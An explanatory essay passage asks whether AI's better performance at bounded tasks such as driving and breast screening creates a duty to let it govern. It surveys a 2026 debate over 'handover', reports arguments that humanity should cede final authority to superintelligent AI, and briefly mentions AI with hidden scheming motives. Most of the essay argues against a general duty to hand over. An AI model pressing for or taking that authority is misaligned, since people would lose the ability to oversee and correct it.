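# Does AI's superiority in bounded tasks create a duty to let it govern?

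## The argument that better performance obliges people to let AI govern

According to the argument from better performance, people ought to let artificial intelligence (AI) govern them once it makes better decisions than they do. The argument starts from work that AI already does well. If a computer drives more safely than a person, more people will die if the person keeps driving, so it seems wrong to keep the person at the wheel. It seems wrong for the same reason not to use a program that finds tumours doctors miss. Supporters think this reasoning also applies to parliaments and ministries.

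Driving a route and reading a scan are bounded tasks, meaning they have an agreed goal, a measurable result and clear limits. Governments do many bounded tasks too, such as forecasting next year's tax receipts, but they also settle what a society should aim at, which people disagree about. Ceding rule to an AI means giving it the final say over a society's collective decisions, including which questions to consider and what aims to pursue in deciding them. When people do this by choice, writers in the 2026 debate call it "handover" or "handoff".

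The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explained the newer word "handoverism" as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give AI control of its future. Only the "should" concerns the argument here, since someone can expect AI to end up in charge and still dread it.

The argument became a public dispute in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any person. By Mills's account, proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, it is logical for humans to drive far less, if at all. They also argue that if AI proves better than people at finding cures and averting catastrophes, it would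 be "irrational — or even unethical" for people to keep control. If keeping control is unethical, people have a duty to hand it over.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People who make decisions for others ought to use the best available method of making them.
2. Where AI outperforms people, as in some driving and some diagnosis, AI is the best available method.
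3. Governing is also a matter of making decisions well.
4. AI will come to make the decisions of government better than people do.
5. So people ought to cede rule to AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A hospital that kept using a worse test out of habit would wrong its patients. Public officials plausibly take on a similar duty with their office, since a minister more or less promises to do the job as well as the available means allow. This duty can be moderate. It requires officials to have a strong reason for passing over a provably better method, but it doesn't demand perfection or unlimited spending.

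The claim that governing is a matter of deciding well has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading, that good decisions matter in governing, is obviously true, because bad decisions about war or famine are among the worst things that governments do. The conclusion needs the strong reading, that deciding well is all there is to governing, or at least outweighs whatever else there is. But refereeing a football match is also a matter of making good calls, and a spectator doesn't become the referee by having sharper eyes.

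The spectator lacks what political philosophers would call authority, the power to give others a duty to obey. They often distinguish it from legitimacy, the moral permission to impose decisions, by force if necessary. A legitimate tax office does no wrong when it seizes what people owe. If it also has authority, people have a duty to pay before anyone comes to collect. Skill is separate from both. The country's best tax economist may know more than the whole finance ministry and still have no right to send out tax bills.

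Some philosophers think skill should count heavily in deciding who rules. Epistocracy is rule by those who know most or are most likely to decide correctly. Its best-known recent defender, Jason Brennan, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that incompetent rule presumptively wrongs the people under it. Letting an AI govern because it decides better would be a form of epistocracy.

### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

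"Let AI decide" can mean at least four things. Suppose a city lies on a tidal river, and an AI predicts floods better than any of the council's engineers.

- A duty to consult: the council must ask the AI and take its answer seriously before voting, and then votes as it thinks best.
- A duty to defer on one question: deference is acting on another's judgement in place of one's own. The council must put the flood wall where the AI recommends, even if most councillors would have put it elsewhere. It still chose the question, and it can take the question back.
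- A permission to cede rule: the city would do nothing wrong if it gave the AI the final say over everything, including whether flood walls matter more than schools.
- A duty to cede rule: the city would do wrong if it kept the final say for itself.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. A long record of accurate flood forecasts is a good reason to consult the AI, and perhaps to defer to it about the wall, but it is no evidence that the AI should decide how to weigh walls against schools. Being permitted to hand over a decision also doesn't create a duty to do so. A saver may let a manager who picks shares better run an investment account, but has no duty to, even if declining is a little foolish.

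The premises listed above most directly support the duty to consult the AI, since a council that asks the AI and weighs its answer is already using it. A defender of the duty to let the AI govern must also argue that human control would make the AI's decisions worse, and that nobody has a strong enough claim to a share in ruling to outweigh that loss.

### Who draws which conclusion

Before the present dispute, academic philosophy already had a cautious version of the argument, which includes only a duty to consult AI. It begins with the weaknesses of human judgement: people tire, they give first impressions too much weight, and political experts tend to grow more confident without growing more accurate. It then moves from machines that had overtaken people at the board game Go and at classifying slides of lung cancer to politics. Its conclusion is that rulers would have a duty to consult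 an AI on all public business, provided that engineers first build one that is ethical as well as accurate. Until then, governments may experiment with AI advice but have no duty to seek it.

Defenders of this version admit that Go is very different from politics. But the conclusion is modest enough to hold despite considerable doubt, because an adviser who is sometimes wrong can still be worth hearing. They also answer the objection that nobody can hold a machine to account. Punishing a politician does little for the people hurt by a bad decision, they say, whereas engineers can use one error to correct every copy of a system at once.

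The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped human character with no regard for morality, while developers can build AI with moral aims from the start. Intelligence will matter because the coming decisions are hard, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. And if technology moves very fast, human deliberation may take too long.

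Bentham's Bulldog uses a comparison with medicine to answer the objection that letting AI govern would disenfranchise people. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer treatment must have a say in which treatments to develop, and most voters know relatively little about what they are voting on. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that it is at least plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for the decisions it produces. One weakness of the comparison is that patients and researchers agree on what a cancer treatment is for, whereas an election is partly a contest over what government is for. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that electing representatives is already a kind of handover, though voters can remove them at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog tries to allow for this difference by proposing that an early handover to AI should ideally be reversible through some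 legal process, such as a constitutional convention.

The bare premises leave open the option of keeping humans in charge and having them consult the AI, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control would make decisions worse. Giving a rank amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess grandmaster, would not improve the play. Likewise, if the AI has better judgement, it will usually be right when it and the humans disagree, so a human veto will mostly block good decisions. People are also most likely to ignore the advice they most need. Bentham's Bulldog's example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about and would probably go on neglecting whatever an AI told them. This is a serious argument against stopping at consultation, but its weakness is that chess is also a bounded task, in which both players know what counts as winning.

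Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AI should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AI has no hidden scheming motives.
- Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, and a willingness to hold unpopular views and to change them for good reasons.
- No lock-in: values that stay open to revision.
- Coherence: preferences that stay fairly stable over time.
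- Intelligence: enough for the decisions in question, and immense superiority over people before most decisions pass to it.
- Testing: a good record on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

Bentham's Bulldog would probably prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but thinks current models, including Claude, are not coherent enough to hold the office. On this argument, people would have a duty to let AI govern only if future models became coherent enough.

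Part of this case has little to do with performance. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, and fears that humans would neglect their interests on a vast scale. If these beings had political rights, they would eventually be numerous enough to put AIs in charge of nearly every decision. This argument concerns who deserves a vote, so a reader could accept or reject it regardless of how well they think AI governs.

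Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also defends handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads Alexander as describing several versions and seeming to favour the fifth, which he titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. Parekh lists five visions that also end with "God"; the milder ones are "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Alexander, writing in October 2026, compares robot legislators with robot refuse collectors. If legislating is a service like refuse collection, a city has little reason to mind who supplies it, so long as the work is done well. The argument depends largely on whether legislating is that sort of service. Alexander's "I'd rather" also expresses a preference, which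 is closer to a permission to cede rule than to a duty.

### The dispute of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Mills's account the day it appeared and called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but sees it as a separate matter whether an AI should drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software. He thinks more freedom for AI in such tasks is in many cases clearly desirable and will save many lives. He would still slow or stop some of this automation, for instance where it threatens severe job losses or where AI builds the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision.

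Amodei can grant that AI would make better decisions and still deny that people ought to let it govern, because he objects on other grounds. He wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of greater efficiency or safety. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

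Some readers doubt that this has always been Amodei's view. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

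The remarks that Mills collected vary in how well they fit the distinction between bounded tasks and governing. In February Amodei spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which mostly fits, since many such cases are bounded tasks. A passage from 2024 fits less well. In it he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans, and who gets what is a central political question. But he offered this only as one possibility and added that the distribution could derive from human values. He has also said that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is incompatible with a general duty to defer to the better decision-maker.

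Amodei's rivals publicly took the same side. Castro reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture in October. He published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own view and not necessarily the company's. He mostly disputes a prediction. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. Ball argues against inevitability that believers, if told five or ten years ago what AI can do today, would have expected far more joblessness than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies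 began to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go.

Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is a different kind of answer from Amodei's. If AI never gets far enough ahead of people, it may never govern better than they do, and the question of a duty need not arise. But the proposal doesn't rebut the argument that better performance would create a duty, and it depends on the limits being real. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

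Teslo, a scientist and writer, raises the more basic objection that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under handover, or at what point most of humanity would consent to it. Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but thinks its opponents have no workable plan. He considers every alternative he knows of worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, people who build it anyway may have to choose among kinds of handover, however well or badly AI governs. This argument rests on the lack of alternatives, so the safety record of self-driving cars has no bearing on it.

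## What creates the duty in driving and diagnosis

A duty to defer to AI because it performs better is most plausible in driving and in reading scans. Amodei distinguishes tasks like these from governing. To judge whether he is right, we need to know which features of these tasks create the duty.

### Driverless taxis against human drivers

The best-documented driverless cars belong to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs a taxi service. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared these taxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They took the human rates from police crash records and state mileage figures, and sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions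 between vehicles at intersections, and its own comparison of crash types is consistent with that finding.

Newer figures from Waymo itself cover far more driving, with 271.3 million miles completed without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

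Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. So they read the account of each driverless incident and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them.

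Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 3% higher. According to Streetsblog (2026), the smaller reduction in San Francisco may only reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

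These results are weak evidence about other driverless cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The evidence therefore supports at most a duty to use particular systems on the kinds of road where someone has checked that they drive safely, not a general duty to let AI drive.

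### Breast screening with AI support

The strongest evidence in diagnosis comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

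*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reported the final results.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
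|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, in situ (not yet grown into nearby tissue) | 68 | 45 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
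| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome, though, was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count in this trial but not yet an established effect.

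A radiologist also still read every mammogram. The clinics let the AI decide only whether a second radiologist should look. MASAI is therefore good evidence for a duty to consult AI, and for deference on that one question, but it did not test an AI that diagnoses alone. Reading scans also doesn't represent diagnosis in general. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, and it treats these separately from open-ended reasoning, where a doctor has to turn scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan.

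### The older record of statistical prediction

Researchers found that formulas could match experts long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a released prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

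Both reviews measured how well predictions matched recorded outcomes. A parole board can learn from such work which prisoners are most likely to reoffend, but not how much risk to the public to accept for the sake of a prisoner's freedom. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't create a duty to hand over the whole decision. At most, Meehl and Grove support a duty to use the rule for the prediction, and even that depends on conditions the studies happened to meet, such as having a recorded outcome to check against.

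### Seven features behind the duty

Comparing these cases suggests seven features that make an AI system's better performance a reason to defer to it. One is an agreed goal, which gives "better" a single meaning. Another is the power to withdraw the system, which limits the harm from a mistake. The other five help people judge whether the system is better.

1. An agreed goal. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators all want fewer injuries, so someone who insists on a more dangerous driver is making a mistake by standards they share. Where people want different things, someone who turns down the system may simply want something it was not built to deliver.

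2. A measurable result. An injury or a tumour leaves a record that outsiders can count. Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's claims because crash reports were public. Without such records, the duty would rest on the developer's word.

3. Many similar cases. Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Numbers like these separate skill from luck, and they make it likely that the next case will resemble those already tested. After 80,033 women, MASAI's gain in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance, and it became clear only with the full sample. Rare events need far more cases. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers at their usual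 rate would have had only about one, so the zero proves very little.

4. Fast feedback. A duty to defer should last only as long as the system performs well, so people need to find out quickly when it stops. A crash usually comes to light the same day. An interval cancer can take two years, and by then the developer may have changed the system. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, researchers found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. Here the update looks like an improvement, but only new results could show that. Feedback matters for people too, since expert intuition becomes reliable only with long practice in regular conditions.

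5. A fair human comparison. The duty is to use the best available method, so the system has to beat whatever people would otherwise use, under the same conditions. MASAI did this well, because chance decided which women got which kind of reading. Nobody has randomly assigned journeys to Waymo and to human drivers, so researchers have to adjust for roads, areas and reporting habits.

6. A standard the system cannot alter. A car can't change what counts as a broken leg, and an AI that reads scans has no influence over whether a tumour appears a year later. A good record is therefore evidence of good work. If the system could shift the standard, it might earn the same record by doing so.

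7. A person or regulator who can refuse or withdraw it. People can reasonably defer on less than perfect evidence if they can stop when things go wrong. Teoh and colleagues recall two driverless programmes that closed after notorious crashes: Uber's, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's, after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A passenger can also refuse a driverless taxi, but the pedestrian crossing in front of it can't, so a regulator has to be able to refuse on the pedestrian's behalf.

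The duty is also stronger in driving and screening because the stakes are high and people lose little by deferring to AI. In screening, deferring may even free resources. According to AJMC's *Change is Coming*, Gommers suggested that AI could give radiologists time for other clinical work and so perhaps shorten waiting times.

### How far driving and screening meet the list

The goal of breast screening is less settled than it first appears. People want to avoid deaths from breast cancer, but deaths take many years to count, so researchers use proxies instead, such as the number of cancers found. That proxy is risky because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Finding it counts as a success, even though she goes through treatment for nothing.

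MASAI cannot fully settle how much overdiagnosis occurred. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, on the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so are probably cancers that would have surfaced later and are easier to treat now. Others might never have surfaced. Sensitivity can't separate the two, since every cancer found at screening raises it.

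Much of the gain is probably real. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the more dangerous kind, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also points out that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That seems the more likely interpretation. But even with a perfect count, two well-informed women could disagree about how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable for each death avoided.

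Driving has a similar conflict between speed and safety. A taxi that never exceeded walking pace would injure hardly anyone, but it would be too slow for most passengers. *A scalable model for child road safety in low- and middle-income countries* describes a project near schools in Vietnam where the rate of crashes that students reported fell by 53% alongside lower speeds and safer road layouts. The estimate is rough, because it compares surveys of three schools before the project with ten after it. Still, a city could probably prevent many injuries by slowing traffic, with or without AI, and most cities accept some of those injuries in exchange for shorter journeys. Legislators and councils largely make that choice when they set speed limits. Waymo's record shows that its cars crash less under the existing limits, but it doesn't help decide whether those limits are right.

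Crashes per mile also leave out some effects on a city. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues analysed were empty, which is one reason fewer people got hurt. That benefits the public, but if driverless taxis add enough traffic, the extra miles could cancel out that benefit.

The human benchmark depends partly on researchers' choices. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's own comparison uses 3.77. Much of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The two sources also count Waymo's crashes differently, with Teoh and colleagues using 0.28 per million miles and Waymo using 0.67, so both find a reduction of just over 80%. Comparing Waymo's higher count with the lower human rate is unfair to Waymo,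 but even then its cars' rate is about 55% below that of human drivers. On these figures, Waymo's cars have an advantage with either benchmark, though its size varies.

It is harder to say which human drivers belong in the benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than drivers who "can be impaired or drowsy". A Streetsblog headline called the human bar "way too low". By contrast, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state road-safety officials, complained in the group's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting what human drivers do.

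Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars either with people as they actually drive or with people driving as well as they could. The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A regulator deciding whether to license a fleet should mostly use the average human driver, because the fleet will replace journeys by all sorts of drivers. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to drive tonight needs a comparison with other sober, careful drivers, and a smaller advantage over them would mean a weaker duty. A city can therefore have a duty to allow driverless taxis even if the same crash record doesn't give every resident a duty to stop driving.

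Tasks are bounded to different degrees, even within a single hospital. Spotting a suspicious shadow on a mammogram is tightly bounded. Deciding whether to treat a small in situ cancer is less so, because the answer depends partly on whether the patient fears the disease or the surgery more. Deciding how much of the health budget should go to screening rather than mental health care is less bounded still, and the MASAI results would be only one of many considerations.

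## Check whether the political question has a correct answer

People mostly agree on the goal in driving and screening, but they often disagree about it in government. That alone doesn't defeat the argument from better performance, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. A jury may split over whether the defendant fired the shot, although the defendant either did or didn't. Philosophers call a standard procedure-independent if it makes a decision right or wrong whatever procedure produced it. A raffle has no such standard, because no ticket is the correct winner before the draw, and the holder has a claim to the prize only because the draw was fair. An AI could be better than people at reaching political decisions if those decisions are like verdicts, but not if they are like raffles, because then there is no right result to find.

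### Facts, means and ends in one pension decision

Suppose a country pays a state pension from age 65, and the pension fund is heading for a shortfall. A minister proposes raising the age to 68.

Part of the decision depends on facts, such as how long today's 50-year-olds will live, how many people will be paying into the fund in 2050, and how many roofers can still do their job at 67. These questions have correct answers, even if nobody will know some of them for decades, and an AI could plausibly forecast them better than a ministry does.

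Another part of the question is how to achieve a given aim. If the aim is to keep the fund solvent for forty years, the government can raise the pension age, raise contributions, pay smaller pensions or combine the three. There is also a correct answer to which option works at the lowest cost, but only if the aim is complete. Solvency alone would favour abolishing pensions, since a fund that pays nothing can't run out of money. To rule that out, the government has to add that pensioners shouldn't be poor, define what counts as poor, and decide how much it would take from workers to prevent it. People therefore have to settle most of what they were arguing about before the question of means has a single answer.

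Those trade-offs are questions about ends. A higher pension age saves younger workers from higher contributions but takes years of retirement from older workers. If roofers die younger than lawyers, roofers lose a larger share of their retirement. How much should a roofer's lost year count against a lower payroll tax for a 25-year-old? Better forecasts may change people's minds about this, but even an AI that had predicted every death rate correctly would need an answer to that question before it could recommend an age.

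### The case for correct answers about ends

In 1986, the philosopher Joshua Cohen set out an influential version of the view that political decisions can be correct. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015), Cohen wanted "an independent standard of correct decisions", meaning an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus or the outcome of votes. A vote then expresses a belief about which policy meets the standard, and voters can learn from what others believe. Cohen took the standard from John Rawls: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and a principle that allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Roughly, the right pension age would then be the one in the system that does most for the worst-off, and a majority that voted for 68 could be mistaken.

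The political theorist Hélène Landemore also defends democracy as a way of finding correct answers, and Equality by Lot's *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason* (2016) says she means answers about ends as well as means. Ng distinguishes a weak version of such arguments, in which democracy only has to do better than chance, from a strong version, in which it does at least as well as any alternative. Both versions assume that correct answers exist, so Landemore's defense of democracy also supplies one premise of the argument for AI rule. If there is a correct pension age, it makes sense to ask whether an AI would find it more often than voters.

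Some readers will doubt that moral statements can be true. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) tries to reassure them by assuming very little about truth. He means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Even people who think moral statements express emotions or commitments can accept this, as long as they are willing to call anything unjust.

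Estlund also argues against denying such truths. Civil rights campaigners typically want fair laws, and they would not count an unfair law as fair because it won a vote. If no law is better than another until a procedure has chosen it, their aim is confused, and so is a roofer's complaint that 68 is unfair. This is a good argument that some political questions have correct answers, since almost everyone who argues about politics assumes so, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Perhaps 75 would be unfair to roofers, but there is no correct choice between 66 and 67.

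### Looking for the will of the people

Perhaps the standard is what the people want. The political scientist William Riker thought that the phrase "what the people want" often refers to nothing. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes his verdict that populism fails "merely because it is empty". Riker relied on the fact that majority preferences can run in a circle. Ingham's example is a choice about a war, but a pension shortfall can produce the same pattern. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three remedies for the shortfall.

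| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Raise the age | Raise contributions | Cut pensions |
| Group B | Raise contributions | Cut pensions | Raise the age |
| Group C | Cut pensions | Raise the age | Raise contributions |

Groups A and C prefer raising the age to raising contributions. Groups A and B prefer raising contributions to cutting pensions. But groups B and C prefer cutting pensions to raising the age. Whichever option the government chooses, two-thirds of the people would prefer another. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that many other ways of combining preferences run into similar difficulty.

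Political theorists disagree about how often this happens. Gerry Mackie argued that such circles are rare, partly because groups in laboratory experiments reach a decision even when the theory seems to predict endless cycling. Ingham replies that a group can reach a decision while a majority of its members would still prefer a different one. The experimenters had set up preferences with no overall winner to see how people would behave.

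Whether one option beats all the others depends on the question. If a country is choosing only the pension age, and everyone prefers ages closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other age in a majority vote. If three voters want 65, 67 and 70, for example, 67 beats both 65 and 70. But when a group divides a budget among three uses, there is almost never an overall winner, because some majority can nearly always find a different split that its members prefer. The pension decision resembles the budget decision once contributions and monthly payments are also negotiable.

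Riker's argument is strongest against the idea that voting creates a popular will. It is weaker against Cohen, who treats votes as fallible evidence about justice. If the three groups above were judging which remedy is fairest, the circle in their votes would show that they disagreed, but one remedy could still be the fairest.

### Fair procedures and open debate

Pure proceduralists judge a decision only by the procedure that produced it. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process was fair, both politically and in how people form and share their judgements. One attraction of such views is that losers can accept the result without conceding that they were wrong. A voter who wanted 65 can accept 68 and still think it a poor choice.

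Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could set its pension age by flipping a coin. Everyone would have an equal chance to affect the outcome, because nobody could affect it, and a coin flip costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept this, so Estlund concludes that people want votes to count partly because they expect voters to show some intelligence about what should be done.

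A proceduralist can reply that a fair procedure, unlike a coin flip, has to take people's reasons into account. But if those reasons bear on which pension age is better, some ages must be better than others before anyone votes. Estlund finds it odd that many theorists of deliberation value debate about the merits of policies while denying that policies have merits apart from the debate. He counts the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas among them and charges him with "political nihilism". Trejo-Mathys argues in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that this misreads Habermas.

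Schwartzberg suggests how votes could rest on reasons without an independent standard of correctness. Citizens would vote according to their judgement of their own interests as members of a wider community. A roofer knows things about working at 67 that the ministry may not, so there can be good reason to count the roofer's judgement even if there is no correct retirement age. This seems a better response than fairness alone to the objection that a coin flip would also be fair. But it still assumes some standard of correctness, since the roofer can be wrong about what would be good for roofers.

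Estlund (2009) combines the two approaches in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, comparing democracy with a jury trial. He argues that a verdict can bind people even when it is mistaken, but only because trials have some tendency to get the facts right. If juries convicted at random, jailers would have little reason to respect their verdicts. On this view, an independent standard matters, but a decision can be binding even when it fails to meet that standard.

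In a 1967 essay, Hannah Arendt worried that truth "precludes debate, and debate constitutes the very essence of political life". She thought politics had to respect factual truths, such as Germany's invasion of Belgium in August 1914, as its limits. But she held that claims about justice or equality should enter politics through persuasion and agreement, never as truths that settle the matter. For pensions, this would mean accepting the size of the shortfall and arguing about whether 68 is fair.

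Estlund answers that a moral truth can't be a despot, because only a person can rule over another person. That addresses the fear of truth itself, but not the fear of someone who claims to know it and has the power to end the argument. An AI with the final say could be in that position. Arendt's view also need not imply that all value judgements are equally good. According to *Judging Politically*, the theorist Linda Zerilli reads her as allowing that some are better than others, without treating them as claims to truth.

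### Failures that nearly everyone recognises

People who disagree about justice may still agree on what counts as a disaster. Estlund lists six disasters, which he calls primary bads: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He chose them because they matter enormously, differ from one another, are few enough to study, and look bad from every reasonable point of view. The labels are shorthand, since a war of self-defence may be justified, and an economic collapse isn't a disaster in his sense if keeping the old system would have been worse.

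Estlund uses the list to estimate how well a government decides in general. When a scientific theory's checkable predictions are correct, people have more reason to trust its other implications. Similarly, a government that reliably avoids the six disasters probably does better than chance on other matters. Estlund leaves it to empirical research to determine whether democracies meet this test.

The list gives those who favour AI rule a promising argument, because no reasonable voter wants a famine, but it leaves most of the pension decision open. Pension ages of 65, 67 and 68 would probably all avoid the six disasters. If the shortfall were large enough to threaten the whole economy, the list would rule out doing nothing, but it wouldn't settle whether workers or pensioners should pay. The same is true of much of a legislature's ordinary work. Burglary sentences, inheritance tax, school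 curricula and abortion law can all be gravely unjust without causing any of the six. Estlund leaves apartheid off the list while calling it a gross injustice, and he grants that a government could avoid every primary bad and still do terribly by the full standard of justice.

People who agree that every disaster on Estlund's list is bad can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent one. Everyone wants fewer deaths in an epidemic, but closing schools may save some lives while harming children's education, and how much education to give up for each life saved is a question about ends. Closing schools could also damage the economy, and Estlund doesn't say how to weigh one disaster against another. He also thinks a country may have to sacrifice less to prevent a famine abroad than one at home, and people will disagree about how much less.

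Primary bads therefore set a minimum that any government should meet, and an AI that helped people meet it would be valuable. It is less clear that success at this would carry over to the rest of government, as Estlund hopes it does for democracies. An AI might prevent famines because it forecasts harvests very well, but people would learn little from that about how it would weigh the roofer against the 25-year-old.

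### Bentham's Bulldog's dilemma about moral facts

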